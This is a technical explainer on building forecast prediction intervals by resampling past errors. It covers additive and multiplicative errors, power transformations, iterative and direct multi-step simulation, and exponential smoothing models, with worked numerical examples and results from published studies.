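Kaack and colleagues recommended that the agency publish the standard deviations of its forecast errors. It did so in the 2020 and 2022 reviews, with a table covering horizons of up to 15 years after the first projection year. The table follows their method, using log errors for prices and percentage errors for nearly everything else, including net imports.

The latest review, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), moves from tables of percentage differences toward charts of trends across the agency's scenarios. It comes with a viewer and a data file of selected projections from most scenarios since 2005. Forecasters can combine these projections with outcomes to calculate additive or multiplicative errors and check how the errors vary with the level.

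Past errors in EIA's main projection, the Reference case, may not apply to its newest projections. According to EIA's *AEO2026 Release Presentation* (2026), the 2026 outlook has a "Counterfactual Baseline" and ten side cases. The past errors are a good guide to the new baseline only if the agency produces it in much the same way as the Reference case.

The agency also publishes a monthly outlook with forecasts up to two years ahead. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (Agovic, 2026) applied the same four methods to 17 quantities from this outlook, using forecasts from 2004 to 2024. The recorded errors generally scored better than the normal curves, especially for volatile quantities with many extreme errors. The normal curves understated the chance of large price spikes. Monthly forecasts provide many more errors than yearly ones, which may explain why the ranking differs from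 that of Kaack and colleagues. Agovic also followed their approach to measuring errors, so this study does not show whether adding or scaling is better either.

### Comparisons of the two forms

Tests that change only the form of the errors are hard to find. The sales test by Wang and colleagues came close, but the result described earlier concerns the middle of the samples, so it is weak evidence about whether the intervals had the right width.

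In *Bootstrap prediction intervals for power-transformed time series*, Pascual, Romo and Ruiz made a related comparison using artificial series whose logs followed simple linear models. They fitted those models to the logs, then compared several 95% intervals for each series with 1,000 simulated future values. One interval was symmetric around the forecast in the original units. For another, they assumed normal errors in logs and converted the ends of the interval back to the original units. For a third, they used a bootstrap in logs and converted the samples back.

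The table gives averages over 1,000 artificial series of 100 observations each. An ideal interval would miss 2.5% of outcomes on each side.

| Errors in logs | Interval | Coverage | Outcomes below / above | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, three steps ahead | Symmetric | 94.7% | 0.0% / 5.3% | 3.68 |
| | Normal in logs | 94.1% | 2.9% / 3.0% | 3.54 |
| | Bootstrap in logs | 93.8% | 3.0% / 3.2% | 3.40 |
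| Skewed, one step ahead | Symmetric | 99.99% | 0.01% / 0.0% | 4.41 |
| | Normal in logs | 94.4% | 5.6% / 0.0% | 4.05 |
| | Bootstrap in logs | 94.9% | 3.0% / 2.1% | 2.15 |

With normal errors, the symmetric interval had the best overall coverage, but all its misses were on one side. A firm that set its stock by the interval's upper end would run out about twice as often as planned. With skewed errors, both intervals that assumed normality were about twice the ideal width of 1.99, while the bootstrap interval was only 8% wider than the ideal.

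The test provides limited evidence about adding errors because it did not include an additive bootstrap with a fixed set of errors. The width of the symmetric interval also grew in proportion to the level of the forecast, so the comparison shows how much worse intervals become when they ignore skew. The design of the artificial series favoured logs as well.

Pascual and colleagues also tested a correction that multiplies the ends of the interval by the factor used to convert a median forecast into a mean. This correction made the intervals worse. For three-step forecasts with normal errors, it raised the average width from 3.54 to 4.07 and left 4.9% of outcomes below the interval and 1.7% above. This fits the earlier point that quantiles need no such correction.

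### Power transformations

Pascual and colleagues' method also works with powers, which give options between adding errors and scaling the forecast. The forecaster raises the data to a power λ, fits the model, adds resampled errors on the transformed scale and converts the results back. A power of 1 leaves the data unchanged and so amounts to adding errors, while logs, used in place of a power of 0, amount to scaling the forecast. The usual Box–Cox form, (y^λ − 1)/λ, connects the two cases smoothly because it approaches ln y as λ approaches 0.

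The slope b in the earlier check is about 1 − λ, where λ is the power used in the transformation, because a small error on the transformed scale corresponds to an error in the original units roughly proportional to ŷ^(1−λ). A cube root (λ = 1/3), for example, suits errors that grow with the two-thirds power of the forecast.

The cube roots of the past forecast of 150 and its outcome of 135 are 5.313 and 5.130, so the error on the transformed scale is −0.183. The cube root of a new forecast of 300 is 6.694. Adding the error gives 6.511, and cubing that gives a sample of 276, which is between the multiplicative sample of 270 and the additive one of 285. Resampling e/ŷ^b with b = 2/3 also gives 276. These two methods agree closely when errors are small relative to the forecast and differ more when errors are large.

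Pascual and colleagues applied the cube root to 77 months of sales of an engineering product. Chatfield and Prothero had taken logs of the same data in 1973 because the seasonal swings grew with sales, but Wilson objected that a power of 0.34 fitted better. Pascual and colleagues fitted their model to the first 65 months and forecast the other 12.

The 80% bootstrap interval was 105 units wide one month ahead, 389 units six months ahead and 258 units twelve months ahead. The model's uncertainty on the transformed scale does not shrink as the horizon grows, so the interval must have narrowed after month six because the forecast for month twelve was lower. Adding the same errors in sales units at every forecast level could not produce this pattern.

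They compared the bootstrap with intervals that assumed normal errors on the transformed scale. Both had the same coverage, though twelve outcomes are too few to say much about coverage. The bootstrap intervals were narrower in 16 of the 18 reported combinations of horizon and probability, by up to 8%.

A transformation that evens out the size of the errors may still leave them far from normal. After Pascual and colleagues took logs of a series on bank reserves, the errors were still strongly skewed and had many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. Resampling the errors can keep this shape. But the method treats the power λ as known, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about it. The dispute over the sales data suggests that this uncertainty can matter.

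### Drawing from similar cases

A forecaster with a long record can avoid choosing a power by drawing errors only from past cases with similar forecasts. These can be the cases in the same bin as the new forecast, or the cases with the nearest forecasts. With 500 past errors and a new forecast of 300, the pool might be the 50 errors whose forecasts were closest to 300.

If the pool contains only errors from forecasts between 280 and 320, adding and scaling give almost the same result. For a new forecast of 300, an error of 20 on a past forecast of 280 gives a sample of 320 when added and 321 when scaled. The pool can also reflect changes in skew, which scaling errors by a single power of the forecast cannot always do. For example, small forecasts might have errors with a long upper tail, while large ones have symmetric errors.

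The method leaves a much smaller pool of errors. With 50 errors, each tail outside a 95% interval corresponds to little more than one error, compared with 12 or 13 in the full record. Wider bins contain more errors but bring back the dependence on level. The method also doesn't help when the new forecast is higher than any in the record, because all the nearest cases are lower. The forecaster still has to decide how errors grow beyond the range of the data.

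Kaack and colleagues tried a related approach on the energy projections, giving more weight to the errors they expected to be most relevant. One version did this using nearest neighbours. Weighting improved on the unweighted pool of recorded errors for only some quantities, but they thought it might work better for forecasts with more data.

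## How does an iterative model carry samples from one step to the next?

An iterative model forecasts one step at a time, so its error pool holds only one-step errors. To simulate a value several steps ahead, the forecaster draws a new error for every step:

1. Forecast the first step from the data up to the origin.
2. Draw an error from the pool and add it to the forecast.
3. Treat the sum as an observation and forecast the next step from it.
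4. Draw another error, add it to the new forecast, and continue in the same way to step h.

This gives one sample path. The forecaster repeats the procedure from the forecast origin many times with new draws, then takes the quantiles of the simulated values at each step. The textbook chapter *Uncertainty Quantification* describes the simplest case, a random walk, in which each path is the last observation plus a running total of drawn errors.

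In the earlier sales example, the model predicts 0.7 times the latest month plus 0.3 times the month before, and the July forecast is 970. If the firm draws an error of +30, simulated July sales are 1,000. The August forecast on this path is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 1,000, instead of the point forecast of 979. A draw of −50 then gives simulated August sales of 950, and the September forecast is 0.7 × 950 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 965. From September on, both months used in each forecast are simulated, so actual sales affect the path only through them.

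### Two steps with errors of ±1

A smaller model makes it possible to list every path. Suppose each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus an error,

$$y_{t+1} = 0.8\,y_t + e_{t+1},$$

the last observation is 10, and the pool contains just two errors, −1 and +1. The forecast for step one is 8.

| First error | Simulated step one | Forecast for step two | Simulated step two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7 | 5.6 | 4.6 or 6.6 |
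| +1 | 9 | 7.2 | 6.2 or 8.2 |

The point forecast for step two is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is also the average of the four simulated values. If the forecaster added only a one-step error to 6.4, the samples would be 5.4 and 7.4. They would span 2 units instead of 3.6 because this method omits the first step's error, 80% of which carries into the second step.

Three steps give eight paths in the small model. With ten errors in the pool and a horizon of twelve months, there are 10¹² paths, so forecasters draw paths at random instead of listing them all. Simulated values can lie further from the point forecast than the largest error in the pool. In the small model, three errors of −1 in a row put the third value 2.44 below its forecast.

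To find how fast the spread grows, write φ for the coefficient 0.8 and substitute each step into the next:

$$y_{T+h} = \varphi^h y_T + \sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\varphi^{\,j} e_{T+h-j}.$$

The first term is the point forecast and the sum is the forecast error. If the one-step errors are independent and have variance σ², their variances add up to

$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma^2\left(1 + \varphi^2 + \dots + \varphi^{2(h-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

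For φ = 0.8 and σ = 1, the variance at step two is 1.64, the same as the variance of the four values in the table. The standard deviation rises from 1.28 at step two to 1.66 at step ten, and it never exceeds 1.67 because the effect of old errors fades. In a random walk, φ is 1, so old errors keep their full effect and every term in the sum is 1. The variance at step h is therefore hσ², which gives the √h rule for the naïve forecast and a standard deviation of 3.16 at step ten.

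The forecaster can run the simulation without these formulas, but they show what can go wrong with it. If the errors in the pool average 0.1 instead of zero, the offset accumulates, approaching 0.5 in the model with φ = 0.8 and reaching 1.2 after twelve steps of a random walk. Centring the errors therefore matters more here than for a single draw. Independent draws also understate the variance if neighbouring errors are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 in a random walk, the true variance at step two is 2.6σ², but independent draws give only 2σ².

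Feeding the ends of an interval forward also gives the wrong quantiles. With normal errors and σ = 1, the 90% quantile at step one is 8 + 1.28 = 9.28. Applying the model to this value and adding another 1.28 gives 8.71 for step two, but the correct quantile is 6.4 + 1.28 × 1.28, or about 8.04. The shortcut's result is too high because it combines a large error at both steps, which has less than a one in ten chance of happening.

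### Totals over several steps

A firm that places one order to cover two periods needs an interval for total demand. The forecaster can get one directly from the sample paths by adding up the values in each path and taking quantiles of the totals. In the small model, the four totals are 11.6, 13.6, 15.2 and 17.2, with a standard deviation of 2.06. If the forecaster treated the forecast errors in the two periods as independent, the variances of 1 and 1.64 would add to 2.64, for a standard deviation of only 1.62. This is too small because it ignores that a high first value tends to be followed by a high second value.

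According to Snyder and Grose (1996), in *Business Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, business software for managing stock typically made the mistake of assuming that demand in each period was independent. It therefore understated the variance of demand over a delivery period, and firms ran short too often. Snyder and Grose instead simulated exponential smoothing models recursively, refitting the model in each repetition. A thousand repetitions took 30 to 60 seconds on their computer.

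A method can also build paths without feeding simulated values back into the model. *Simulation-Augmented Multi-Step Split Conformal Prediction for Aggregated Forecasts* (2026) collects past errors at every horizon and centres them separately for each horizon. It then draws blocks of consecutive errors, joins them until they cover the whole horizon, and adds them to the point forecasts. This produces intervals for monthly values, annual totals and growth rates. Errors keep their dependence on each other only within a block, so short blocks may understate the spread of an annual total.

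### Nonlinear models

In the linear example, the average of the simulated values equalled the iterated point forecast. This is not generally true of nonlinear models. Suppose the next value is y²/10, where y is the current value and is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The next value is then 6.4 or 14.4, with a mean of 10.4. Feeding the average of 8 and 12 into the model gives 10²/10 = 10, which is too low.

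The gap comes from the curvature of the model. For a smooth function f and an input with mean μ and variance σ²,

$$E[f(y)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\mu)\,\sigma^2.$$

In the example, f″ is 0.2 and σ² is 4, so the correction is 0.4. It is positive for a curve that bends upwards, negative for one that bends downwards and zero for a straight line. Its size grows with the uncertainty of the input, so it tends to be larger at later steps.

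Simulation accounts for the curvature automatically because the forecaster applies the model to 8 and 12 separately. Adding a second error of ±2 gives samples of 4.4, 8.4, 12.4 and 16.4, which are centred on 10.4. An interval centred on the iterated forecast of 10 would be 0.4 too low, even if it had the right width.

Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, give a general version of the procedure. They write the model as y_{t+1} = G(y_t, e_{t+1}), where G can be linear or nonlinear and y_t can stand for several recent values. The simulated value two steps ahead is

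$$y^*_{T+2} = G\big(G(y_T, e^*_{T+1}),\, e^*_{T+2}\big),$$

and longer horizons add further layers. The forecaster fits G, centres the residuals, draws h of them for each path and takes quantiles of the results. The mean or the median of the simulated values can serve as the point forecast.

Even in a linear model, iterating one-step medians can give the wrong multi-step median. Suppose the errors of a random walk are −1 with probability 2/3 and +2 with probability 1/3, so their mean is zero. The median change in one step is −1, and iterating it gives −2 for two steps. But the possible changes over two steps are −2, +1 and +4, with probabilities 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, so the median is +1. Simulated paths give the correct median here as well.

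Wu and Politis prove that, as the amount of data grows, the distribution of the simulated values approaches the true distribution of the future value at any fixed horizon. They assume that the model has the right form, that its estimated coefficients approach the true ones, and that the errors are independent draws from one distribution. They also assume that the model pulls large values back, as multiplying by 0.8 does. This rules out y²/10, under which 12 becomes 14.4, then 20.7, then 43. It also rules out the random walk, although recursive simulation still makes sense for a random walk.

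The theorem allows the size of the errors to vary with the level, in models of the form

$$y_{t+1} = m(y_t) + s(y_t)\,e_{t+1},$$

where m gives the forecast and s scales the error. On each path, the forecaster calculates s from the latest simulated value, so a path that has wandered upwards can have larger errors from then on. Politis and Wu (2023), in *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, extend the method to models that specify no formula for m or s. The forecast from a value of 50, for example, can be a weighted average of what followed past values near 50, and the scale of the error can come from the same cases.

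However, Wu and Politis assume that s is bounded. If errors are proportional to the forecast, s grows without limit, so their proof does not apply to the multiplicative bootstrap.

### Compounding ratios

To carry ratios forward, the forecaster multiplies each one-step forecast by a drawn ratio and feeds the product back into the model. If the forecasting rule is 0.8y, the last value is 10 and the ratios are 0.9 and 1.1, the values at step one are 7.2 and 8.8. The values at step two are 5.18, 6.34, 6.34 and 7.74. Each equals 6.4, the two-step forecast without ratios, times the product of the two ratios on its path (0.81, 0.99, 0.99 or 1.21).

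Forecasters most often meet compounding ratios in exponential smoothing. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* presents each smoothing method as a pair of models, one with additive errors and one with multiplicative errors. With equal smoothing weights, the two share point forecasts but not intervals, as in the Holt-Winters example. The labels have the form ETS(error, trend, seasonal), with A for additive, M for multiplicative and N for none. The simplest multiplicative model, ETS(M,N,N), is

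$$y_t = \ell_{t-1}(1+\varepsilon_t), \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1}(1+\alpha\varepsilon_t).$$

Here ℓ is the level, which serves as the forecast; ε is the relative error; and α is the smoothing weight. If the level is 100, α is 0.3 and the forecaster draws a relative error of −10%, the simulated value is 90 and the new level is 97. The next relative error drawn applies to 97.

Multiplying ratios makes the variance grow faster than adding errors does. Each step multiplies the expected square of the level by 1 + α²σ², where σ² is now the variance of the relative error. The variance at step h is therefore

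$$\ell_T^2\left[(1+\sigma^2)(1+\alpha^2\sigma^2)^{h-1} - 1\right],$$

compared with ℓ_T²σ²[1 + (h − 1)α²] for additive errors that start out the same size. The two are almost equal when errors are small. For α = 0.8, σ² = 0.1 and a level of 100, the standard deviations at step ten are 96 and 82.

The shape of the distribution changes too. Sums of many independent errors of similar size tend towards a normal distribution, but products of ratios become more skewed with every step. In *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data*, Akram, Hyndman and Ord (2008) calculated two sets of intervals for a starting level of 100 and σ² = 0.1, one assuming normal relative errors and the other using a modified model in which the logs of the ratios are normal.

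| α | Steps ahead | ETS(M,N,N), normal errors | Modified model, normal logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 38 to 162 | 52 to 175 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 14 to 186 | 37 to 189 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 38 to 162 | 52 to 175 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −88 to 288 | 14 to 326 |

The interval from −88 to 288 uses the correct variance for ETS(M,N,N), but a normal distribution is the wrong shape for a series that must stay positive. Akram and colleagues concluded that the normal approximation is adequate for estimating the model and forecasting one step ahead, but gets worse as the horizon grows.

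This is also why the authors of smooth, a forecasting package for the R programming language, advise simulation. The smooth package's *Forecasting time series using smooth functions* recommends a setting that uses exact formulas for purely additive models and simulation for all others. In an additive model, the forecast error is a weighted sum of one-step errors, so normal errors give a normal total with a known variance. Two steps of ETS(M,N,N) multiply the level by

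$$(1+\alpha\varepsilon_1)(1+\varepsilon_2) = 1 + \alpha\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \alpha\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2.$$

The last term is a product of errors, which is not normally distributed even if both errors are. Longer horizons produce many more such terms, and models with trends and seasonality mix products with sums. The smooth package's variance formula is only approximate for these models. Its user guide, *Augmented Dynamic Adaptive Model*, describes simulation as slower but more accurate.

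By default, the package simulates 1,000 paths, so about 25 lie beyond each end of a 95% interval. The probability beyond each end should be 2.5%, but it varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. With 10,000 paths, the standard deviation falls to about 0.16 points.

### Paths that drift towards zero

A simulation with multiplicative errors can have the right mean at every step while most of its paths decline. For example, if ETS(M,N,N) has α = 1 and equally likely relative errors of −10% and +10%, each step multiplies the value by 0.9 or 1.1. The average of these factors is 1, so the mean stays at its starting value. But one fall and one rise together multiply the value by 0.99. After 100 steps, the median path has had 50 of each and ends at about 0.61 (0.99⁵⁰) times the starting value.

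Only about 31% of paths end above their starting point, but the mean stays at 1 because some of them rise a long way. A path with 60 rises and 40 falls ends at 4.5 times its starting value, while one with 40 rises and 60 falls ends at 0.08 times. After 1,000 steps, the mean is still 1, but the median is less than 1% of the starting value.

Akram and colleagues show that such paths converge to zero with probability one. They use Kakutani's theorem on products of independent positive variables, each with a mean of 1. Let X = 1 + αε be the factor for one step and let a be the mean of √X. Because the square root curve bends downwards, a is less than 1 unless X is constant. After t steps, the mean of the square root of the product is aᵗ, which shrinks to zero. Since the square root cannot be negative, it must be close to zero on most paths when its mean is close to zero, and so must the product.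 In the example, a is about 0.9987, so aᵗ is 0.88 after 100 steps and 0.29 after 1,000.

The problem arises whatever the shape of the distribution of X, as long as the factors are independent, positive and variable, with the same distribution and a mean of exactly 1. Resampling ratios from a pool does not avoid it if the forecaster has divided them by their mean, because they then meet these conditions.

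The decay may take a long time to appear. Akram and colleagues simulated three series of 2,000 steps with α = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 30% for the relative errors, and all three tended to decay. With those settings, the typical path halves about every 170 steps. If the standard deviation is 5%, halving takes about 6,000 steps, so the decay is irrelevant to a twelve-month forecast.

Centring the logs of the ratios keeps the median constant instead. In the ±10% example, the forecaster divides both factors by √0.99, so that a fall and a rise cancel exactly. The average factor is then about 1.005, and the mean rises by 65% over 100 steps. The two kinds of centring change a single draw by only half a percent, but over a long horizon the forecaster has to choose whether to keep the mean or the median constant. The modified model of Akram and colleagues leaves this choice open by letting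 the average log ratio differ from zero.

### Infinite variance

Some smoothing models that mix addition and multiplication have a worse problem. Akram and colleagues explain it with ETS(A,M,N), which has additive errors and a growth factor, b, that multiplies the level:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1}b_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \beta\varepsilon_t/\ell_{t-1}.$$

The second equation divides by the level. With a level of 100, β = 0.1 and an error of 2, the growth factor changes by 0.002. If the level has fallen to 0.1, the same error changes the growth factor by 2, enough to triple the next forecast if the factor was 1.

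With normal errors, the level always has some chance of coming this close to zero. The growth factor then depends on a ratio of two normal variables, which takes extreme values so often that it has no mean and an infinite variance. The problem first affects the forecast at step three. The first error changes the level, the second error divided by that level changes the growth factor, and the growth factor is used to compute the third value.

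Hyndman and Akram (2017), in *Some nonlinear exponential smoothing models are unstable*, identify eleven unstable models among the 30 in the ETS family. For eight of them, all with a multiplicative trend, the mean is undefined and the variance infinite from step three. The other three have additive errors and multiplicative seasonality but no multiplicative trend. In these, an error divided by the level changes a seasonal factor, which the model next uses a full season later. The same problem therefore starts at step m + 2, where m is the number of periods in a season, or step 14 for monthly data. Purely additive models and Holt-Winters with multiplicative errors and seasonality do not have this problem.

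The result requires the level to have a positive probability density around zero. A bootstrap draws from a finite pool, so the variance of its simulated values is finite unless some path brings the level to exactly zero. The simulation will show nothing unusual if no combination of errors brings the level near zero, but if a few paths come close, the mean and variance can change greatly from run to run. Quantiles are less sensitive because they depend on how many paths are extreme, not how extreme they are.

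If a series stays far above zero, its simulated paths are very unlikely to go negative over a short horizon. For the occasional cases when they do, Akram and colleagues suggest either discarding any path that goes negative or replacing values below a small positive number with that number. Both methods raise the mean of the simulated values. If many paths need correction, the forecaster should use a different model.

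A multiplicative trend can produce huge forecast errors even in a model outside the group of eleven. In the smooth package's guide, a model with multiplicative errors and a damped multiplicative trend forecasts 336 steps of an artificial series of half-hourly electricity demand, with values around 30,000. The forecasts miss by 142 on average when the software estimates the trend's smoothing weight as zero, but by about 160 trillion when the user fixes the weight at 0.1.

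### A bootstrap for multiplicative error models

Economists use a related family, multiplicative error models, for series such as trading volumes and the volatility of share prices. A common form is

$$y_t = \psi_t u_t, \qquad \psi_t = a_0 + a_1 y_{t-1} + a_2\psi_{t-1},$$

where ψ is the one-step forecast and u is a positive ratio with a mean of 1. ETS(M,N,N) fits the same formula, with a₀ = 0, a₁ = α and a₂ = 1 − α. The usual conditions for a multiplicative error model exclude this case, because they require a₀ to be positive and a₁ + a₂ to be less than 1. The positive constant stops paths from drifting to zero. With a₀ = 0.2, a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.7, the forecast can never be below 0.2, and the series has a long-run mean of 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1.

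Perera and Silvapulle (2021), in *Bootstrap based probability forecasting in multiplicative error models*, developed two bootstraps for this family. One resamples past ratios:

1. Fit the model and divide each observation by its fitted forecast to get the ratios.
2. Divide the ratios by their average, so that their mean is exactly 1.
3. Simulate an artificial history with drawn ratios and refit the model to it.
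4. Return to the actual last observations, calculate the next forecast with the refitted coefficients, and multiply it by a drawn ratio.
5. Feed the simulated value and its forecast back into the equation, and continue to the chosen horizon.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and take quantiles.

Suppose the last observation is 2, its fitted forecast is 1, and the refitted coefficients are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The next forecast is 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.1. If the drawn ratio is 0.5, the simulated value is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the following forecast is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 1.1 = 1.025.

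The other bootstrap draws the ratios from a fitted distribution, such as the exponential, instead of from the recorded ratios. This is more efficient if the distribution is right.

Perera and Silvapulle prove that both versions are valid in large samples. Given the observed data, the probability that the future value falls below the bootstrap's 90% quantile approaches 90% as the series gets longer, and the same holds for any other quantile and any fixed horizon. The main conditions are that the forecasting equation has the right form, the series is stationary, and the ratios are independent and satisfy a condition slightly stronger than finite variance. Forecasts must also stay above some positive constant. The version with a fitted distribution also requires the right type of distribution.

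They tested that version on artificial data, with 1,000 simulated series for each design and 1,000 bootstrap repetitions for each series. The designs combined two forecasting equations with several distributions for the ratios. Coverage was close to the stated probability two and four steps ahead. But the fitted model always included the true one as a special case, so these tests do not show what the coverage would be if the model were wrong. The tests also did not include the version that resamples recorded ratios.

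Perera and Silvapulle compared the two versions on real data, the daily volatility of the S&P 500 index. They fitted the models to 1,518 days and tested the intervals on the next 312. Their fitted distribution was the Burr distribution, which passed their tests of fit when four alternatives failed.

| Stated probability | Days ahead | Coverage, fitted distribution | Width | Coverage, resampled ratios | Width |
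|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 78.5% | 0.027 | 73.0% | 0.039 |
| 80% | 4 | 85.1% | 0.033 | 68.3% | 0.043 |
| 95% | 2 | 95.5% | 0.055 | 91.6% | 0.084 |
| 95% | 4 | 96.4% | 0.071 | 90.3% | 0.101 |

The intervals from resampled ratios were wider but contained fewer outcomes, which suggests that they were in the wrong place. The separate results for upper bounds support this. Two days ahead, only 10% of outcomes exceeded the resampled 80% quantile, so at most 10% exceeded the 90% quantile, which is the upper end of the 80% interval. Since 27% of outcomes missed the interval, at least 17% fell below it, compared with the intended 10%.

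Resampling may not have caused the worse results, because the two versions also used different methods to estimate the forecasting equation. The method paired with resampling left ratios that were strongly correlated over as many as 30 days. Independent draws cannot reproduce that correlation, and the correlation suggests that the fitted equation missed some of the pattern in the data. A fairer test would use the same fitted equation for both versions and change only the source of the ratios.

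## How does a direct model form its samples for each horizon?

A direct model needs only one drawn error for each forecast sample, however distant the date. For a horizon of h steps, the forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a model that predicts the value h steps ahead from the data available at the origin.
2. Apply the same method at past origins and record each h-step error or ratio.
3. Calculate the new h-step forecast, ŷ.
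4. Draw one error e* or ratio u* from the pool and calculate ŷ + e* or ŷ × u*.
5. Repeat step 4 many times and take quantiles.

A direct model forms its samples for each horizon as it does for one step ahead, but draws from a pool of past errors at that horizon. Wang and colleagues also describe it as the one-step calculation with only the forecast date changed. The forecaster doesn't feed forecasts back into the model, because every input is known at the forecast origin. When a firm forecasts August sales in June, the pool already reflects the uncertainty about July, because past two-month-ahead errors include the effects of surprises in both months.

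Each horizon needs its own model and its own pool. In an example from *Direct multi-step forecaster*, a guide to the Python forecasting package skforecast, the software fits 36 models to forecast 36 months. The training data cover 168 months, and each model uses the latest 15 months as inputs. That leaves at most 153 training examples for the model forecasting one month ahead and 118 for the model forecasting 36 months ahead.

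Forecasters can also fit models only for the horizons they need. In *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting*, Gangwar, Bains and Brahma (2026) use horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 hours. For each horizon and quantity, they train seven models and average their forecasts. They divide each past error by the spread of the seven forecasts at that time, then multiply the result by the spread of the seven new forecasts. The intervals so formed widen when the models disagree, regardless of the forecast's level. For solar radiation, they also keep separate errors for each hour of the day, because errors at noon are poor predictors of errors at dawn.

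### The 0.8 example with one draw

In the small model used earlier, each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus an error of −1 or +1, and the last observation is 10. Substituting one step into the next gives

$$y_{t+2} = 0.64\,y_t + 0.8\,e_{t+1} + e_{t+2}.$$

The direct two-step model therefore has a coefficient of 0.64, and its forecast is 6.4. Its errors, 0.8e_{t+1} + e_{t+2}, are −1.8, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.8. Adding one drawn error to the forecast gives 4.6, 6.2, 6.6 or 8.2, the same four samples that the iterative model produced with two draws.

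Ratios work the same way here. Each two-step ratio is the product of two one-step ratios, and multiplying 6.4 by the two-step ratios reproduces the iterative samples.

The samples match exactly only if the direct coefficient is the square of the one-step coefficient. A forecaster who estimates both from data might get 0.80 and 0.61, although the square of 0.80 is 0.64. The pool must also contain the four two-step errors in equal numbers, which requires independent one-step errors and, in practice, a long record.

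The distribution of two-step errors or ratios must also be the same for every starting value. Suppose the one-step forecast is 2 + 0.8y instead of 0.8y. If the outcome is 1.1 times the one-step forecast twice in a row, it ends up 18.8% above the two-step forecast when the series starts at 10, but 20.7% above when it starts at 100. A direct pool mixes ratios from different starting values, whereas the iterative simulation calculates the effect for the current starting value.

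The direct pool can be more accurate when the one-step errors are not independent. In the earlier random walk with correlated errors, independent one-step draws understated the two-step variance. The recorded two-step errors of the naïve forecast have the correct variance because each is the sum of two consecutive one-step errors.

### Overlapping errors

Longer horizons leave fewer errors to sample from. A test period of 60 months gives 60 one-month errors but only 49 twelve-month errors. The newest twelve-month error also comes from a forecast made a year ago, so the pool is slow to reflect a change in accuracy.

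The errors of successive forecasts also overlap. In the 0.8 model, the two-month error of a forecast made in June is 0.8 times July's one-month error plus August's. For a forecast made in July, it is 0.8 times August's plus September's. Both include August's error, so the two-month errors have a correlation of 0.8/1.64, or 0.49. Forecasts made in June and August share no one-month errors, so their two-month errors are uncorrelated.

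The h-step errors from origins fewer than h steps apart are generally correlated, so the correlation extends to lag h − 1. Statisticians call this pattern a moving average of order h − 1. It was already known to hold for the best linear forecasts of stationary series, and Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, show that it also holds approximately for many nonlinear and changing series. Politis and Wu count this dependence as a drawback of direct models, along with the fact that they ignore the observations between the origin and the target date.

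Because the errors overlap, a pool of them holds less information than the same number of independent errors would. For the naïve forecast of a random walk, neighbouring twelve-month errors share eleven of their twelve monthly errors and have a correlation of 0.92. A pool of 240 such errors estimates their mean about as precisely as 20 independent errors would and, if the errors are normal, their standard deviation about as precisely as 30 would. One exceptional month can enter twelve of the errors, so a dozen large errors may come from a single event.

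Overlap does not bias the pool, since each error still comes from the right distribution. Keeping only every twelfth error would remove the overlap but leave just 20 errors, with no benefit. The new forecast's error depends only on what happens after the origin, so if the one-step errors are independent, it is independent of every error in the pool. A single random draw is therefore still appropriate.

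Past forecasts can share training data as well as outcomes. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) allows for both in a bound on how far coverage can be from the stated probability. One part of the bound is proportional to √(D/n), where n is the number of past cases and D is roughly the length of the stretch of data behind each case. In the paper's method for whole paths, D is 172 when the training window is 100 observations, the window for measuring the typical error size is 50 and the horizon is 12. If D doubles, about twice as many cases are needed to keep this part of the bound the same. The formula shows how quickly the problem shrinks with more data, but it contains an unknown constant, so it cannot be used to calculate the coverage error for a particular pool.

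Wang and Hyndman use the dependence between errors to adjust intervals. They predict the new h-step error from two models, a moving average of past h-step errors and a regression on errors at shorter horizons from the same origin. For daily electricity demand in Victoria, this made intervals 19% narrower three days ahead and 22% narrower seven days ahead than a version that treated each horizon separately. In a nonlinear simulation, however, the intervals three steps ahead were wider. Longer horizons also require more history, according to *conformalForecast* (2026), which covers software for the method.

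### Separate distributions do not make a path

Fitting the models separately gives one distribution for July and another for August, but doesn't show which July values go with which August values. In the 0.8 example, the samples are 7 and 9 for step one and 4.6, 6.2, 6.6 and 8.2 for step two. Drawing the two steps independently can pair 7 with 8.2, even though a series at 7 can only move to 4.6 or 6.6.

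This matters for any question about several dates together, such as the two-period total discussed earlier. If the errors at the two steps, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.28, have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{1 + 1.64 + 2\rho \times 1.28}.$$

| How the forecaster combines the two steps | Correlation | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0 | 1.62 |
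| The true model | 0.625 | 2.06 |
| Adding the two standard deviations | 1 | 2.28 |

Independent draws make the interval for the total about a fifth too narrow. Adding the standard deviations makes it about a tenth too wide, because this assumes the two errors always move together. If the errors were negatively correlated, the spread could be even smaller, as low as 0.28 for normal errors with a correlation of −1.

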